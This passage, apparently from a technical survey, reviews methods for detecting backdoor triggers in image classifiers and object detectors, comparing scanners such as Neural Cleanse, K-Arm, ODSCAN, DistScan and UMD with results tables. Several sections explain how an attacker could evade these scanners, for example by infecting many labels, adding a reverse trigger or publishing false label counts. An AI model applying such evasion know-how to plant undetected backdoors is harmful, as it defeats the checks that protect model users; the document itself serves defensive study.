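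The most useful comparison is with small patches covering 5% to 15% of the sign, because the planted polygons had the same form. In some Trojaned models these patches succeeded more than 80% of the time, but many of them were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When Reese and colleagues set aside patches that shared an original or target label with a planted trigger, clean and Trojaned models looked much the same, and no patch of this form passed 80%, while the planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time.

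This suggests that success rate can distinguish natural triggers from planted ones when both have the same size and position. However, the gap in success rate is not universal, and the natural triggers for the deer label on CIFAR-10 were an exception.

### TABOR: more detailed assumptions about the trigger

In *TABOR*, one of several attempts to improve the search, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) added penalties for features that distinguish false triggers from planted ones. They ran the basic search on one clean and one Trojaned traffic-sign model. Some of the false triggers it found were very large or made of scattered pixels, and others covered the sign. Even when the search found the right trigger, the result often included extra pixels around it.

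They added a penalty for each problem:

- Size: the search pays for large masks and for any colour pattern left outside the mask.
- Scatter: it pays for differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours compact shapes.
- Blocking: if the area under the mask is blanked out, the model should still recognise the original image. A trigger that hides the sign fails this test.
- Extra pixels: the trigger alone, without the image around it, should still produce the target label.

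TABOR also replaces mask size with a score that combines size, compactness, success rate and performance on the last two tests. It then looks for outliers in that score.

Guo and colleagues tested TABOR on German traffic signs and on 50 ImageNet classes. They made 20 Trojaned models for each dataset, one for each combination of five trigger sizes and four image corners. The trigger was a plain square in two of the corners and a Firefox logo in the other two, and the largest triggers covered about a fifth of the image. They report that TABOR correctly distinguished Trojaned from clean models in all these settings, while Neural Cleanse often failed. TABOR was less successful at reconstructing the triggers. On a scale where 1 means the inverted and planted masks match exactly, it scored 0.97 for an 8 by 8 square on a traffic sign, but only 0.02 to 0.42 for the logos on ImageNet.

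Neural Cleanse's poor results are surprising, because Wang and colleagues had found that it could detect white squares up to 14 by 14 pixels on the same traffic-sign dataset, and Guo and colleagues used the same range of sizes. The difference may come from the models, the settings or the random starting points, and it means that a size limit measured in one experiment may not apply to another. The main comparison also included only one clean model for each dataset, too few to estimate how often TABOR raises false alarms.

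TABOR's penalties build in a narrower picture of the attacker. Guo and colleagues consider only simple shapes and common symbols in the corners of the image, on the grounds that a trigger in the middle might hide the object. TrojAI's polygons sit on the traffic sign itself, and there TABOR did much worse. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, compared it with their own scanner, K-Arm, on 3,231 models that were either clean or had polygon triggers:

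| Scanner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 67% | 62% | 71% | 79% |
| TABOR | 80% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| K-Arm | 90% | 76% | 79% | 82% |
| K-Arm with symmetry check | – | 89% | 91% | 89% |

These figures are the shares of models classified correctly. Round 2 had 552 clean models and 276 with polygon triggers, so a scanner that called every model clean would have scored 67%. TABOR and ABS both scored lower than that. Shen and colleagues attribute TABOR's poor results to a huge number of false alarms from natural triggers.

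### K-Arm: watching how fast a trigger shrinks

K-Arm uses the same mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse but also tracks how the search progresses, because a trigger's early size can be misleading. In one Trojaned TrojAI model, the target label's trigger started out very large and was still larger than many others in the fifth round of optimisation, but it kept shrinking after the clean labels' triggers had stopped. Shen and colleagues reason that a clean label may yield a fairly small trigger early on but has no shortcut that would let the trigger shrink much further.

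K-Arm therefore works on one label at a time and chooses the next by a score:

(s₁ − s) / t + 100,000 / s

Here s₁ is the size of the first working trigger for that label, s is its current size, and t is the time already spent on it. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which must be a slip, because it would favour triggers that shrink slowly.) Suppose one label's trigger has gone from 3,000 to 2,000 in 10 units of time, and another's from 900 to 850 in the same time. The first scores 100 + 50 = 150 and the second 5 + 118 = 123, so K-Arm continues with the first even though its trigger is more than twice as large. As the triggers get smaller, the second term dominates the score. K-Arm also picks a label at random 30% of the time, in case the right one has a low score. Choosing labels this way also saves a lot of time.

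Shen and colleagues tracked a sample of 100 Trojaned models from each round. After the first two rounds of optimisation, the target label had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of them. By the end the figure was about 90%. In the remaining 10%, the target label still did not have the smallest trigger, and choosing labels better would not fix this.

K-Arm uses shrinkage only to choose where to search, and its verdict still depends on trigger size. It reports a Trojan if the smallest trigger has a norm below 300 for TrojAI models, or 350 for ImageNet models. Shen and colleagues examined thresholds from 100 to 500 on 40 models from round 2, half of them Trojaned. A recipient has no such set of models, so the objection that Edraki and colleagues raise has some force here. Shen and colleagues also say that filters and composite triggers are outside the method's scope.

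K-Arm's symmetry check handles natural triggers with less computation than Ex-Ray. If two signs look alike, a small patch can make a model classify the first as the second, and another can usually do the reverse. A source-specific Trojan normally works in one direction only, so K-Arm searches in both directions and favours pairs where one is much easier. The check raised average accuracy in rounds 2 to 4 from about 78% to about 89%. An attacker could presumably evade it by planting a second trigger for the opposite direction.

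### Removing the mask

*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces part of the size problem to the mask. Neural Cleanse adjusts the mask and the pattern together, and its search easily gets stuck at a poor solution because the equation multiplies the two. The search also tends to spread tiny changes over many pixels. In one run on a clean CIFAR-10 model, the trigger altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels, mostly with mask values below 0.1, and worked on 66% of test images. The tiny changes mattered, because success fell quickly once Tao and colleagues had cut the trigger to about 150 pixels.

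Instead of a mask, the method gives each pixel two adjustable numbers, one for brightening and one for darkening. An S-shaped curve converts each number into a change between zero and the maximum. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a pixel tends to settle at either no change or a large one, and a penalty on the total change pushes most pixels to no change. A single curve running from full darkening to full brightening would work badly because "no change" would lie on the steep middle, where the search can't easily settle.

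The best-known result comes from a clean ImageNet model. To make the model classify loggerhead turtles as kangaroos, Neural Cleanse altered about 27,000 pixels, more than half the image, and succeeded on 28% of new images. The pixel-wise method altered 822 pixels and succeeded on 70%. When Tao and colleagues kept only the 822 largest changes in the Neural Cleanse trigger, its success rate fell to 22%. Pixel counts, unlike success rates, are a somewhat unfair measure of Neural Cleanse, because it minimises the sum of the mask values and so gains nothing extra from leaving a pixel completely unchanged.

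Nobody had planted a Trojan in this model, so the result shows that the new method finds natural triggers well. A better search also makes the triggers for clean labels smaller, so it helps detection only if the infected label's trigger shrinks more. In two Trojaned TrojAI models, the pixel-wise triggers covered 86 and 351 pixels, compared with 381 and 616 for Neural Cleanse. Yet when Tao and colleagues used their method in K-Arm to scan 300 TrojAI models, accuracy rose by only 2%, from close to 90%.

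The gain was clearer for WaNet, an attack whose trigger slightly warps the whole image. On four public WaNet models, Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices of 1.03 to 1.74 and missed all four, while the pixel-wise method gave 2.25 to 3.15 and flagged them all. Tao and colleagues think the networks had learned to respond to simple features of the warping, such as curly lines, which a few pixels can imitate. A whole-image trigger can therefore have a small substitute, though the attacker may be able to train the network not to respond to it.

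Another option is to judge each label without using trigger size. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compute, for each label, one change that works on many images at once and a separate change for each image. If the label is infected, both kinds of change should exploit the same shortcut and therefore produce similar activations late in the network, whereas the activations should differ for a clean label. The average ROC-AUC was 0.99 on models whose triggers included small dots, crosses and triangles, as well as watermarks. The search for each change still penalizes size, however, and for triggers as spread out as a watermark they suggest repeating it with several penalty weights and checking every result.

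## When the trigger can appear anywhere in the image

A sticker on a stop sign covers different pixels in every photograph, so an attacker who wants a trigger to work on the street can't rely on it appearing in one place in the image. But many scanners make assumptions about where the trigger will be.

Neural Cleanse uses one mask for all the clean images. It can raise the mask values anywhere, so it doesn't require the trigger's location in advance, but it does require a single location that works for nearly all the images.

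Other scanners try a preset list of locations. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes one that only needs to query the model. It stamps squares of a random colour, in several sizes, on clean images at the centres of the four quarters, and counts how often the model confidently switches to a wrong label. If the count stays low, it tries another colour, up to four in all.

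Four places are enough only if the model also responds to its trigger some distance from where the attacker put it. In preliminary tests, Zhang and colleagues moved a trigger around within certain areas of the image without changing its shape, colour or size. It worked every time, whereas a wrong colour or size could reduce its success to zero. They think the trigger works in new positions because of convolution, in which a network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so a filter that responds to the trigger in one place also responds to it in another.

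On 288 models from the third TrojAI round, the method had a ROC-AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for ABS, which needs access to the weights. Trying all four places gave the best accuracy but took about three times as long as trying only the best place. The method would miss a backdoor that responded only in a narrow strip between the four centres.

### One trigger that works everywhere

Suppose a model gives the target label whenever a certain 4 by 4 patch appears anywhere in the image. A 32 by 32 image has 29 × 29 = 841 positions for the patch. The patch fixed at any one of these positions is a static trigger of size 16 that flips every image. The smallest trigger for the target label therefore has a size of at most 16, as it would if the attacker had used only one position. A movable trigger gives the search more solutions to find, so movement alone does not necessarily defeat trigger inversion.

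This shows that a small solution exists, but the search still has to find it. With 841 equally good positions, the search might start by spreading low mask values over several of them. The penalty on mask size should then push it toward a single position, since a second copy of the patch enlarges the mask without flipping more images.

A direct test would train pairs of models that differ only in whether the trigger moves, then scan both. There seem to be no such tests. The closest is the *Odyssey* experiment. Edraki and colleagues placed triggers at random locations because a model that always sees the trigger on the same pixels may memorise the location instead of the pattern. But they also varied the target labels and give only one combined figure for Neural Cleanse.

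Zhang and colleagues write that Neural Cleanse "does not work for our model settings at all" because it uses a fixed location, but they report no score for it. The polygon triggers in their models were at random places on the traffic sign, but some of the Trojans were source-specific and half used colour filters, so Neural Cleanse could have failed for other reasons. K-Arm's results also count against their explanation, because K-Arm uses the same kind of fixed mask and, with its symmetry check, correctly classified 91% of the clean and polygon-triggered models from that round.

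Neural Cleanse can also do badly when the trigger doesn't move. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang and colleagues ran it on 85 Trojaned models whose triggers differed in shape, colour and position from one model to the next. It detected 48 of them and wrongly flagged 31 of 85 clean models. A low score on models with moving triggers is therefore weak evidence that the movement caused it.

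The same researchers found some support for the argument from convolution. When they searched for image changes that strongly activated a Trojaned network's neurons, the trigger pattern sometimes appeared in a different place from the original trigger. They suggest that convolution enlarged the set of triggers that work.

### Several places for one label

An attacker can also plant triggers at a few chosen places, all leading to the same label. *Neural Cleanse* describes a traffic-sign model with nine such triggers: a white 4 by 4 square in each corner, at each edge and in the centre. Each square produced the attacker's label more than 90% of the time.

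One scan found only one of the nine triggers, and getting all nine below a 5% success rate took three rounds of scanning and repair. In each round, the researchers added the inverted trigger to some clean training images, kept the correct labels and briefly retrained the model. The same procedure brought success rates below 1% on handwritten digits and below 5% on two face-recognition models.

The network needed three rounds of repair, which suggests that the nine white squares shared part of their mechanism, although this is only one model. If it had learned one general rule about white squares, a single repair should have disabled all nine, whereas nine unrelated rules should have taken about nine repairs. Other triggers may still work after a repair, so anyone who repairs a model should scan it again.

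An attacker who ties different places to different labels creates a harder problem, because many labels are then infected.

### A trigger tied to an object

A fixed mask does fail if the trigger works only in a certain position relative to an object. The yellow square that Gu and colleagues put near the bottom of stop signs would be such a trigger if the network ignored yellow squares everywhere else. If the sign is on the left in one photograph and on the right in the next, the same pixels can't be near the bottom of the sign in both.

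The search can still flip all the images by putting a copy of the trigger everywhere it might be needed, but this makes the mask larger. Suppose the trigger has a size of 16 and the sign appears in six different positions across the clean images. The mask then needs six copies, with a total size of 96. This is above the cut-off of 84.7 from the earlier ten-label example, so the scanner would miss the backdoor. It would detect a backdoor that needed only five copies, because their total size would be 80.

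This problem is easy to miss in experiments on tightly cropped images. If every picture shows one sign or face in the middle, a given spot on the object is in roughly the same place in every image.

The natural solution is to move the mask with the object, but the scanner then needs the object's location. Object detectors are good models to try this on, because their clean test images come with the objects' positions marked.

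### Why object detectors are hard to search

An object detector finds the objects in an image and draws a labelled box around each one. SSD, a widely used detector, first produces 8,732 candidate boxes for a 300 by 300 pixel image, each with a probability for every label. It then discards boxes with low confidence and, where several boxes with the same label overlap heavily, keeps only the one with the highest confidence. This last step is called non-maximum suppression. On a standard set of photographs, about eight boxes remain per image.

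A Trojan can do more damage in an object detector than in a classifier. It can make the detector mislabel an object, miss it entirely, report an object where there is none, or shift a box away from its object.

In *ODSCAN*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues count the choices a trigger search would face. The search must choose a target label, a place for the trigger and a box for the trigger to affect. A 300 by 300 image contains about 2 billion possible rectangles, and the trigger's place and the affected box could each be any of them. That makes 2 billion squared times the number of labels, not counting the trigger's possible colours and shapes.

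The scanner also has to consider the victim class, which is the class of object the trigger acts on. A detector with 32 classes has 32 × 31 = 992 pairs of victim and target classes.

### How ODSCAN narrows the search

ODSCAN treats the background as another class, so all four kinds of damage become label changes. When a car vanishes, its box changes from "car" to "background". A shifted box involves two changes, because the original box becomes background and a nearby background box becomes the object.

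To choose which pairs of classes to scan, ODSCAN puts random patches on or near the objects of each class and records the average probability of every other label. In one Trojaned model that relabelled horses as bears, "bear" was the most probable label after "horse" for pictures of horses with random patches. Cheng and colleagues explain that poisoning makes the network associate the two classes, and that a random patch can partly act like the trigger. ODSCAN keeps the five highest-scoring pairs, which included the true pair in 35 of 36 Trojaned models tested. Without this step, the scan took 8,565 seconds per model instead of 449.

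ODSCAN then relies on what its developers call locality, the tendency of a trigger to work only near the object it affects. It avoids the problem of the fixed mask by placing the trigger on or around each victim object, so the trigger moves with the object from image to image.

It also avoids choosing the affected box in advance. It first pushes all the candidate boxes in the relevant area toward the target label. After 20 rounds, it weights each box by the probability the box already gives that label. A box at 0.2 then counts 200 times as much as one at 0.001, so the search concentrates on the few boxes that the trigger can flip.

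Finally, the search confines the trigger to a polygon inside a small square, about 6% of the image's width by default. It reports a Trojan if the trigger works on at least 60% of the images and the affected boxes average at least 0.8 confidence in the target label. The confidence requirement helps exclude natural triggers, many of which also succeed more than half the time.

### Results on TrojAI detectors

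Cheng and colleagues compared ODSCAN with four image-classifier scanners that they had adapted to object detection, using models from the two TrojAI rounds on that task:

| Scanner | Trojaned models detected | False alarms on clean models | Accuracy | Hours per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 35% | 20% | 58% | 50.6 |
| TABOR | 32% | 10% | 62% | 52.8 |
| Pixel-wise inversion | 18% | 7% | 56% | 49.7 |
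| ABS | 34% | 14% | 61% | 0.14 |
| ODSCAN | 95% | 6% | 95% | 0.12 |

The older scanners did little better than guessing, even with the best threshold for each. ODSCAN was about 400 times faster than three of them. ABS was nearly as fast as ODSCAN because it also narrows the search before inverting anything, so ODSCAN's advantage over ABS is in accuracy.

The sealed TrojAI tests support these figures. In the harder of the two rounds, which had more kinds of attack, architecture and dataset, ODSCAN had a ROC-AUC of 0.926, and the next-best entry had 0.763. In the easier round, ODSCAN came second with 0.951, and the top entry had 0.963.

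The evidence for locality is thinner. Cheng and colleagues illustrate it with one model and say they saw it consistently in many others, without giving a count. They add that any trigger that worked from far away also worked close to the object. If that holds generally, a trigger that works anywhere should not defeat ODSCAN, for the same reason that it need not defeat a fixed mask.

### Attacks on the whole scene

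Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in a later test, described in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. They trained 216 Trojaned and 72 clean detectors on ordinary photographs. The triggers affected the whole scene. One attack made the detector report false objects throughout the image, another made it miss every object, and a third made it give every object the same wrong label. The first two attacks come from Detector Collapse, which is designed to work wherever the trigger appears.

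ODSCAN flagged none of the 288 models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on locality, the lack of a specific victim-target pair, and its restriction to single-colour patches, which would rule out triggers such as a chessboard pattern.

A trigger that works anywhere in the image also works next to an object, where ODSCAN looks, so position independence is probably not the main reason ODSCAN misses these attacks. The lack of a fixed pair of source and target labels is a better explanation for the attack that creates arbitrary false objects, since that attack has no fixed target label. It explains the other two attacks less well, because "car to background" is a valid pair when every object disappears, and "car to bus" is a valid pair when every object becomes a bus.

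The earlier work also got the opposite result for the third attack. Cheng and colleagues trained 30 detectors with it, and ODSCAN flagged 29 of them and none of 30 clean ones. Their models used synthetic street scenes, which may have been easier. They also describe a search that can vary the colour of each pixel, and show it recovering a trigger that looks like a traffic sign when given the correct target label. That is hard to reconcile with a restriction to solid colours, so the two groups may have run different versions or settings of the program.

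Wang and colleagues increased the optimisation steps from 30 to 100, without success. On another 360 models, which added attacks on individual objects and two more architectures, ODSCAN's average ROC-AUC was 0.58. ODSCAN therefore seems to transfer badly to models unlike those in TrojAI, and locality may be only a small part of the reason.

### Counting labels instead of looking for a trigger

DistScan needs no assumption about where the trigger appears because it doesn't search for one. It runs the detector on clean images and counts the labels of its candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression, ignoring boxes with confidence below 0.0005. A detector trained on unpoisoned data should produce labels in roughly the same proportions as in its training data. Poisoning changes the proportions the detector produces, even on images without the trigger. For example, an attack that relabels objects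 as buses tends to make "bus" more common among the candidates.

DistScan measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the set of label proportions in the training data, Q is the set among the candidate boxes, and M is the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over all labels. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for sets with no label in common. Suppose the training objects were 50% cars, 30% people and 20% signs, while the candidates are 30% cars, 20% people and 50% signs. The divergence is about 0.07. The model counts as Trojaned if this number exceeds a threshold.

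DistScan's average accuracy on the 288 models was 97%. The paper's headline lead of 27 percentage points is over MIA, a scanner that looks for disagreement between two parts of a detector and works only on architectures that have both. On the additional 360 models, DistScan's average ROC-AUC was 0.87 and MIA's was 0.73.

The 97% is somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the models they tested. The method is also sensitive to its settings. For Faster R-CNN, one of the two main architectures, it needs pictures cropped to a single object. With whole photographs, its average accuracy on one dataset fell from 96% to 68%. On the other dataset, raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 caused a similar drop.

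DistScan needs the label counts from the training data, but not the model's weights. TrojAI supplied these counts, and some public models come with them. Someone who downloads a detector from a stranger may have no counts, or only those the stranger published. An attacker could publish false counts that match the Trojaned model's output.

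## When many labels are infected, or the model has very many or very few

An outlier test compares labels with one another, so it depends on how many labels the model has and how many of them are infected. The attacker chooses how many to infect, while the task sets the total, which affects whether there are enough labels to compare and how long the scan takes.

### How many infected labels the test can tolerate

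Suppose four labels in a ten-label model are infected. Their inverted triggers have sizes 30, 32, 34 and 36, and those of the six clean labels have sizes 98, 100, 102, 104, 106 and 110. The median is 99 and the scaled median absolute deviation is 13.3, so the label whose trigger has size 30 has an anomaly index of 5.2. Neural Cleanse flags all four infected labels.

Now suppose five labels are infected, at 28, 30, 32, 34 and 36, and the five clean ones are at 100, 102, 104, 106 and 110. The median is 68, between the two groups, and every label is 32 to 42 away from it. The scaled deviation rises to 53.4, the smallest trigger's index drops to 0.75, and the model passes. With six or more infected labels, the median lies among the infected ones, so any labels that stand out are clean, and the scan ignores them because their triggers are large.

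In practice the test fails well before half the labels are infected. Wang and colleagues gave each infected label its own trigger and increased the number of infected labels until Neural Cleanse stopped detecting them:

| Model | Labels | Most infected labels detected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 8 | 19% |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 24 | 37% |
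| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 | 29% |

The limits are probably lower than in the example because real clean labels are more spread out. Each infected label lowers the median and increases the typical distance from it. If the clean sizes follow a normal distribution, a single infected label among many must be 2 standard deviations below the clean mean to be flagged. When 30% of the labels are infected, each must be about 4.2 standard deviations below. With that many infected, if the standard deviation is more than a quarter of the mean, no trigger can be small enough to be flagged, because its size would have to be negative.

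The search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected label, and in the traffic-sign models the infected labels all had smaller triggers than the clean ones. The method failed only at deciding whether the model was infected. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious user look at the inverted triggers directly, or repair the model without waiting for that decision. When they infected all 43 traffic-sign labels, retraining the model to ignore all 43 inverted triggers cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

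Whether an attacker would infect so many labels depends partly on how much this harms the model's accuracy or makes the triggers less reliable. The digit, traffic-sign and PubFig models could hold a trigger for every label without losing accuracy, so evading the test this way has little downside. In YouTube Face, the triggers became noticeably less reliable once more than 15.6% of the labels were infected, about half the share needed to escape detection.

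### One trigger with a different target for each class

An all-to-all Trojan also infects every label, as some dynamic attacks do, but its trigger sends only one class to any given label, whereas each trigger in the experiment above worked on images from any class. In a balanced ten-label model, an all-to-all trigger therefore flips about 11% of the images that the scan tries to move to a given label. As with a source-specific Trojan, the search has to find something other than the trigger, so inspecting its results may not help either.

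*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) deals with both problems by examining ordered pairs of source and target labels. A ten-label model has 90 such pairs, and an all-to-all Trojan uses only 10 of them, so most pairs are clean even though every label is infected.

UMD first inverts a trigger for each class pair. It can't detect Trojans just by looking for unusually small triggers, because many clean pairs have small natural triggers. When Xiang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the scan flagged every Trojaned model and all ten clean ones.

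UMD therefore checks whether a trigger found for one pair also works for another. Suppose the search finds a trigger that makes the model classify cats as dogs. UMD puts it on pictures of ships and counts how many the model classifies as trucks. If the count is 90 out of 100, the transferability from cat–dog to ship–truck is 0.9. There is little reason to expect a natural trigger for one pair to work for another, but pairs that belong to the same Trojan share a planted trigger.

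UMD then builds a group of pairs that transfer well to one another and poorly to pairs outside the group. Each source class can appear only once, because one trigger can't send the same class to two labels. UMD always finds some group, even in a clean model, so it still has to test whether the model is infected. It takes the reciprocal of each trigger's size, so small triggers give large values, and compares the group's median with the median outside the group. It computes the median absolute deviation only from pairs outside the group, so infected pairs in the group can't distort it.

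The threshold rises with the number of pairs outside the group, N:

θ = Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/N))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal distribution. For ten labels with ten pairs in the group, N is 80 and the threshold is 3.2. For 43 labels with 43 pairs in the group, the threshold is 4.0. Unlike the fixed threshold of 2 in Neural Cleanse, this one accounts for the outliers that occur by chance among many clean values.

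The CIFAR-10 results show the share of models that each scanner flagged. Each Trojaned setting had 20 models, half with a faint overlay and half with a patch:

| Scanner | Clean | Single target | Two pairs | Five pairs | Eight pairs | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 40% | 55% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| ABS | 5%* | 90% | 40% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| K-Arm | 5%* | 100% | 90% | 70% | 65% | 45% |
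| UMD | 10% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 85% | 95% |

*Xiang and colleagues set these rates, over all three datasets together, by choosing the thresholds with the help of known clean models.

Neural Cleanse flagged a smaller share of the all-to-all models than of the clean ones. Its detection rate had already fallen to 20% with two infected labels. The outlier test should still work with two, so the restriction to certain source classes probably caused the failure here.

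The comparison with K-Arm somewhat favors UMD, which had a higher false-alarm rate. The target for UMD was 5%, but the actual rate was 10% on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and 20% on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. Still, UMD's advantage on all-to-all Trojans is too large for the higher false-alarm rate to explain.

A version of UMD that builds several groups can also handle a few separate triggers in one model. It found 28 of the 30 triggers in ten models with three triggers each. But if every label has its own trigger that works on all classes, as in some of the experiments by Wang and colleagues, all 90 pairs are infected. UMD should then have the same trouble as Neural Cleanse, because it would have no clean pairs to compare with.

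#### Judging without a clean majority

Comparisons based on something other than trigger size can have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues' scanner examines the weights in a model's final layer, and they note that all-to-all Trojans leave anomalies in the weights for every class. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) uses a separate variant of its scanner for these Trojans and tests it on 700 all-to-all models. A recipient doesn't know which kind of Trojan to expect, so they would have to run both variants, and each could raise a false alarm.

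Another option is to judge each candidate trigger by a fixed standard. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a trigger with a high attack success rate and reports a Trojan if it finds one, regardless of the other labels. It calculates the success rate differently for single-target, source-specific and all-to-all Trojans. The scanner only needs to run the model, not see its weights, but the user has to specify the kinds of trigger to look for. Popovic and colleagues also count accidental vulnerabilities as backdoors.

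*DISTIL* also uses a fixed threshold. It uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to create a candidate trigger for each pair of labels, then tests how strongly the best candidate shifts predictions. Its accuracy on 11 kinds of all-to-all attack ranged from 81% to 91%.

Extra infected labels help some scanners. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) covers Trojans triggered by pictures of things outside the model's normal classes. It measures success by Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. On CIFAR-10 models with one backdoor, the best score for one common architecture was 0.86. When all ten classes were attacked at once, the paper's method scored 1.00 in most versions, while SODA, an older scanner, scored 0.14 to 0.21.

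### When there are only two or three labels

Many classifiers have just two labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review or "healthy" and "diseased" for a medical scan. Neural Cleanse can't report a Trojan in any of these classifiers. The median lies halfway between the two trigger sizes, so both labels are equally far from it and have an anomaly index of 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67. The index is the same whether the sizes are 99 and 101 or 1 and 1,000.

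A scanner can reach a verdict on a model with three labels, but the verdict is unreliable. If a clean model has trigger sizes of 90, 100 and 102, the first label gets an index of 3.4, which causes a false alarm. If a Trojaned model has sizes of 30, 70 and 100, the infected label, at 30, gets an index of 0.9 and the model passes. The result depends mostly on how close the other two labels' trigger sizes are to each other.

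A fixed threshold on trigger size would avoid comparing labels with each other, but the right threshold varies with the task. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) found that trigger size separated infected from clean labels well within one dataset, but that both kinds of label had larger triggers when the images were larger. They proposed expected transferability, a measure meant to use the same threshold for every task.

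To test whether "healthy" is a target label, the scanner takes some clean images labelled "diseased" (20 in the experiments). For each image, it finds a very small change that makes the model classify that image as healthy, then applies the same change to the other 19. It repeats the search from new random starting points until four attempts in a row flip no additional images. The image's score is the share of the other 19 that at least one of these changes flipped. Expected transferability is the average score over all 20 images, and the scanner counts "healthy" as infected if it is above ½.

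The threshold comes from considering two random images from the same class. The changes found for them may work in both directions, in neither, or in only one. If P(both) and P(neither) are the chances of the first two outcomes, the chance of a one-way transfer is 1 − P(both) − P(neither). By symmetry, half of that goes in each direction. The chance that the first image's change flips the second is therefore

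ET = P(both) + ½(1 − P(both) − P(neither)) = ½ + ½(P(both) − P(neither))

So the average exceeds ½ exactly when more pairs transfer in both directions than in neither. In a clean model, a change that flips two images usually has to be larger than the smallest change that flips either one, so most pairs should not transfer. For example, if 70% of pairs transfer in neither direction and 10% in both, the average is 0.2. In a Trojaned model, the trigger is a small change that flips both images. If 80% of pairs transfer in both directions and 10% in neither, the average is 0.85.

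The formula is exact, but the claim that clean models stay below ½ is mostly empirical. Xiang and colleagues prove it only for a simplified problem with a linear classifier. They also tested pairs of images on six clean neural networks. For most pairs, the smallest single change that flipped both images was larger than the changes needed to flip each one separately.

They tested the method on two-class problems made from six image datasets, in many of which both labels were infected:

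| Search used | Trojaned models with all target labels found | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Small additive pattern | 136 of 145 | 0 of 145 |
| Patch | 103 of 105 | 14 of 145 |

A user who doesn't know the trigger's form would run both searches and accept a false-alarm rate of about 10%, which is still good for a threshold set without example models.

Because the test treats each label separately, it also works on a larger model with several infected labels. The highest average was between 0.65 and 0.99 in nine models with one to three backdoors, and at most 0.27 in three clean models. For these models, the scanner pools all classes except the label under test as sources. It would therefore probably miss an all-to-all Trojan, whose trigger sends only one of the pooled classes to that label.

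*CSO-LLM* (2026), a scanner for language models used as classifiers, combines the two approaches. It runs an outlier test if the model has enough classes and otherwise compares the highest score with a fixed threshold.

### The cost of many labels

Having more labels makes comparisons between them more reliable, but the scan takes longer. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per label for YouTube Face, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels. For more complicated models, such as the Trojan Attack face models with 2,622 labels, they estimate that a scan could take up to 17 days. Splitting the work across several processors shortens the scan but doesn't reduce the total computation.

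Searching for source-specific Trojans takes much longer. At the same speed, the 1.6 million pairwise searches for YouTube Face would take about 278 days. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) describes another pair-by-pair search and identifies growth in the number of classes as its bottleneck. Scanning a CIFAR-10 model, which has only ten classes, took 46 minutes on average.

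#### Stopping early

Neural Cleanse has a faster mode, which relies on the search finding a rough solution quickly and spending most of its time refining it. After each iteration, the scan ranks the labels by trigger size and lists the 100 smallest. This first search stops once at least half of the list has stayed the same from one iteration to the next for ten iterations. The scan then runs the full search on those 100 labels and on another 100 chosen at random, using the random ones to measure how large ordinary triggers are.

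On YouTube Face, the first stage took 35 minutes and the second took 44. The total of 1.3 hours was 75% less than the full scan took, and the infected label's anomaly index hardly changed, from 3.91 to 3.92.

Early stopping can drop the target label. Shen and colleagues give an example from TrojAI in which it kept 5 of 14 labels after ten steps and dropped the target label because its trigger was still larger than most. Early stopping was only 51% to 58% accurate in rounds 2 to 4, but dropping labels explains little of that low accuracy. In round 1, early stopping was 71% accurate and the full scan was 72% accurate. Shen and colleagues put the full scan at 57% for the later rounds, so scanning every label would also have done badly there.

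#### Scheduling and pre-screening

K-Arm keeps returning to labels whose triggers are still shrinking, rather than relying on a single early decision. It starts with N searches for universal Trojans, one per label, and N(N − 1) for source-specific Trojans, one per ordered pair of labels, which makes N² in total. Every search gets two rounds of optimisation before the scheduler begins to choose among them, so a model with 1,000 labels needs a million searches before scheduling starts.

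Shen and colleagues therefore add a pre-screening step that only runs the model on clean images. Training on poisoned images associates the target label with ordinary features of the images' original classes, so the model tends to rank that label fairly high even without the trigger. For a universal Trojan, K-Arm keeps a label if it is among the top 25% of outputs on at least 65% of the images. For a pair of source and target labels, the target must be in the top 25% on at least 90% of the source class's images. On ImageNet, the step reduced 1,000 candidate labels to 20.

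The average scanning times on the TrojAI models, in seconds, were:

| Scanner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 624 | over 30,000 | over 30,000 | over 30,000 |
| Neural Cleanse, stopping early | 508 | 3,708 | 3,483 | 3,210 |
| K-Arm | 276 | 1,957 | 1,740 | 1,624 |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | – | 141 | 166 | 111 |
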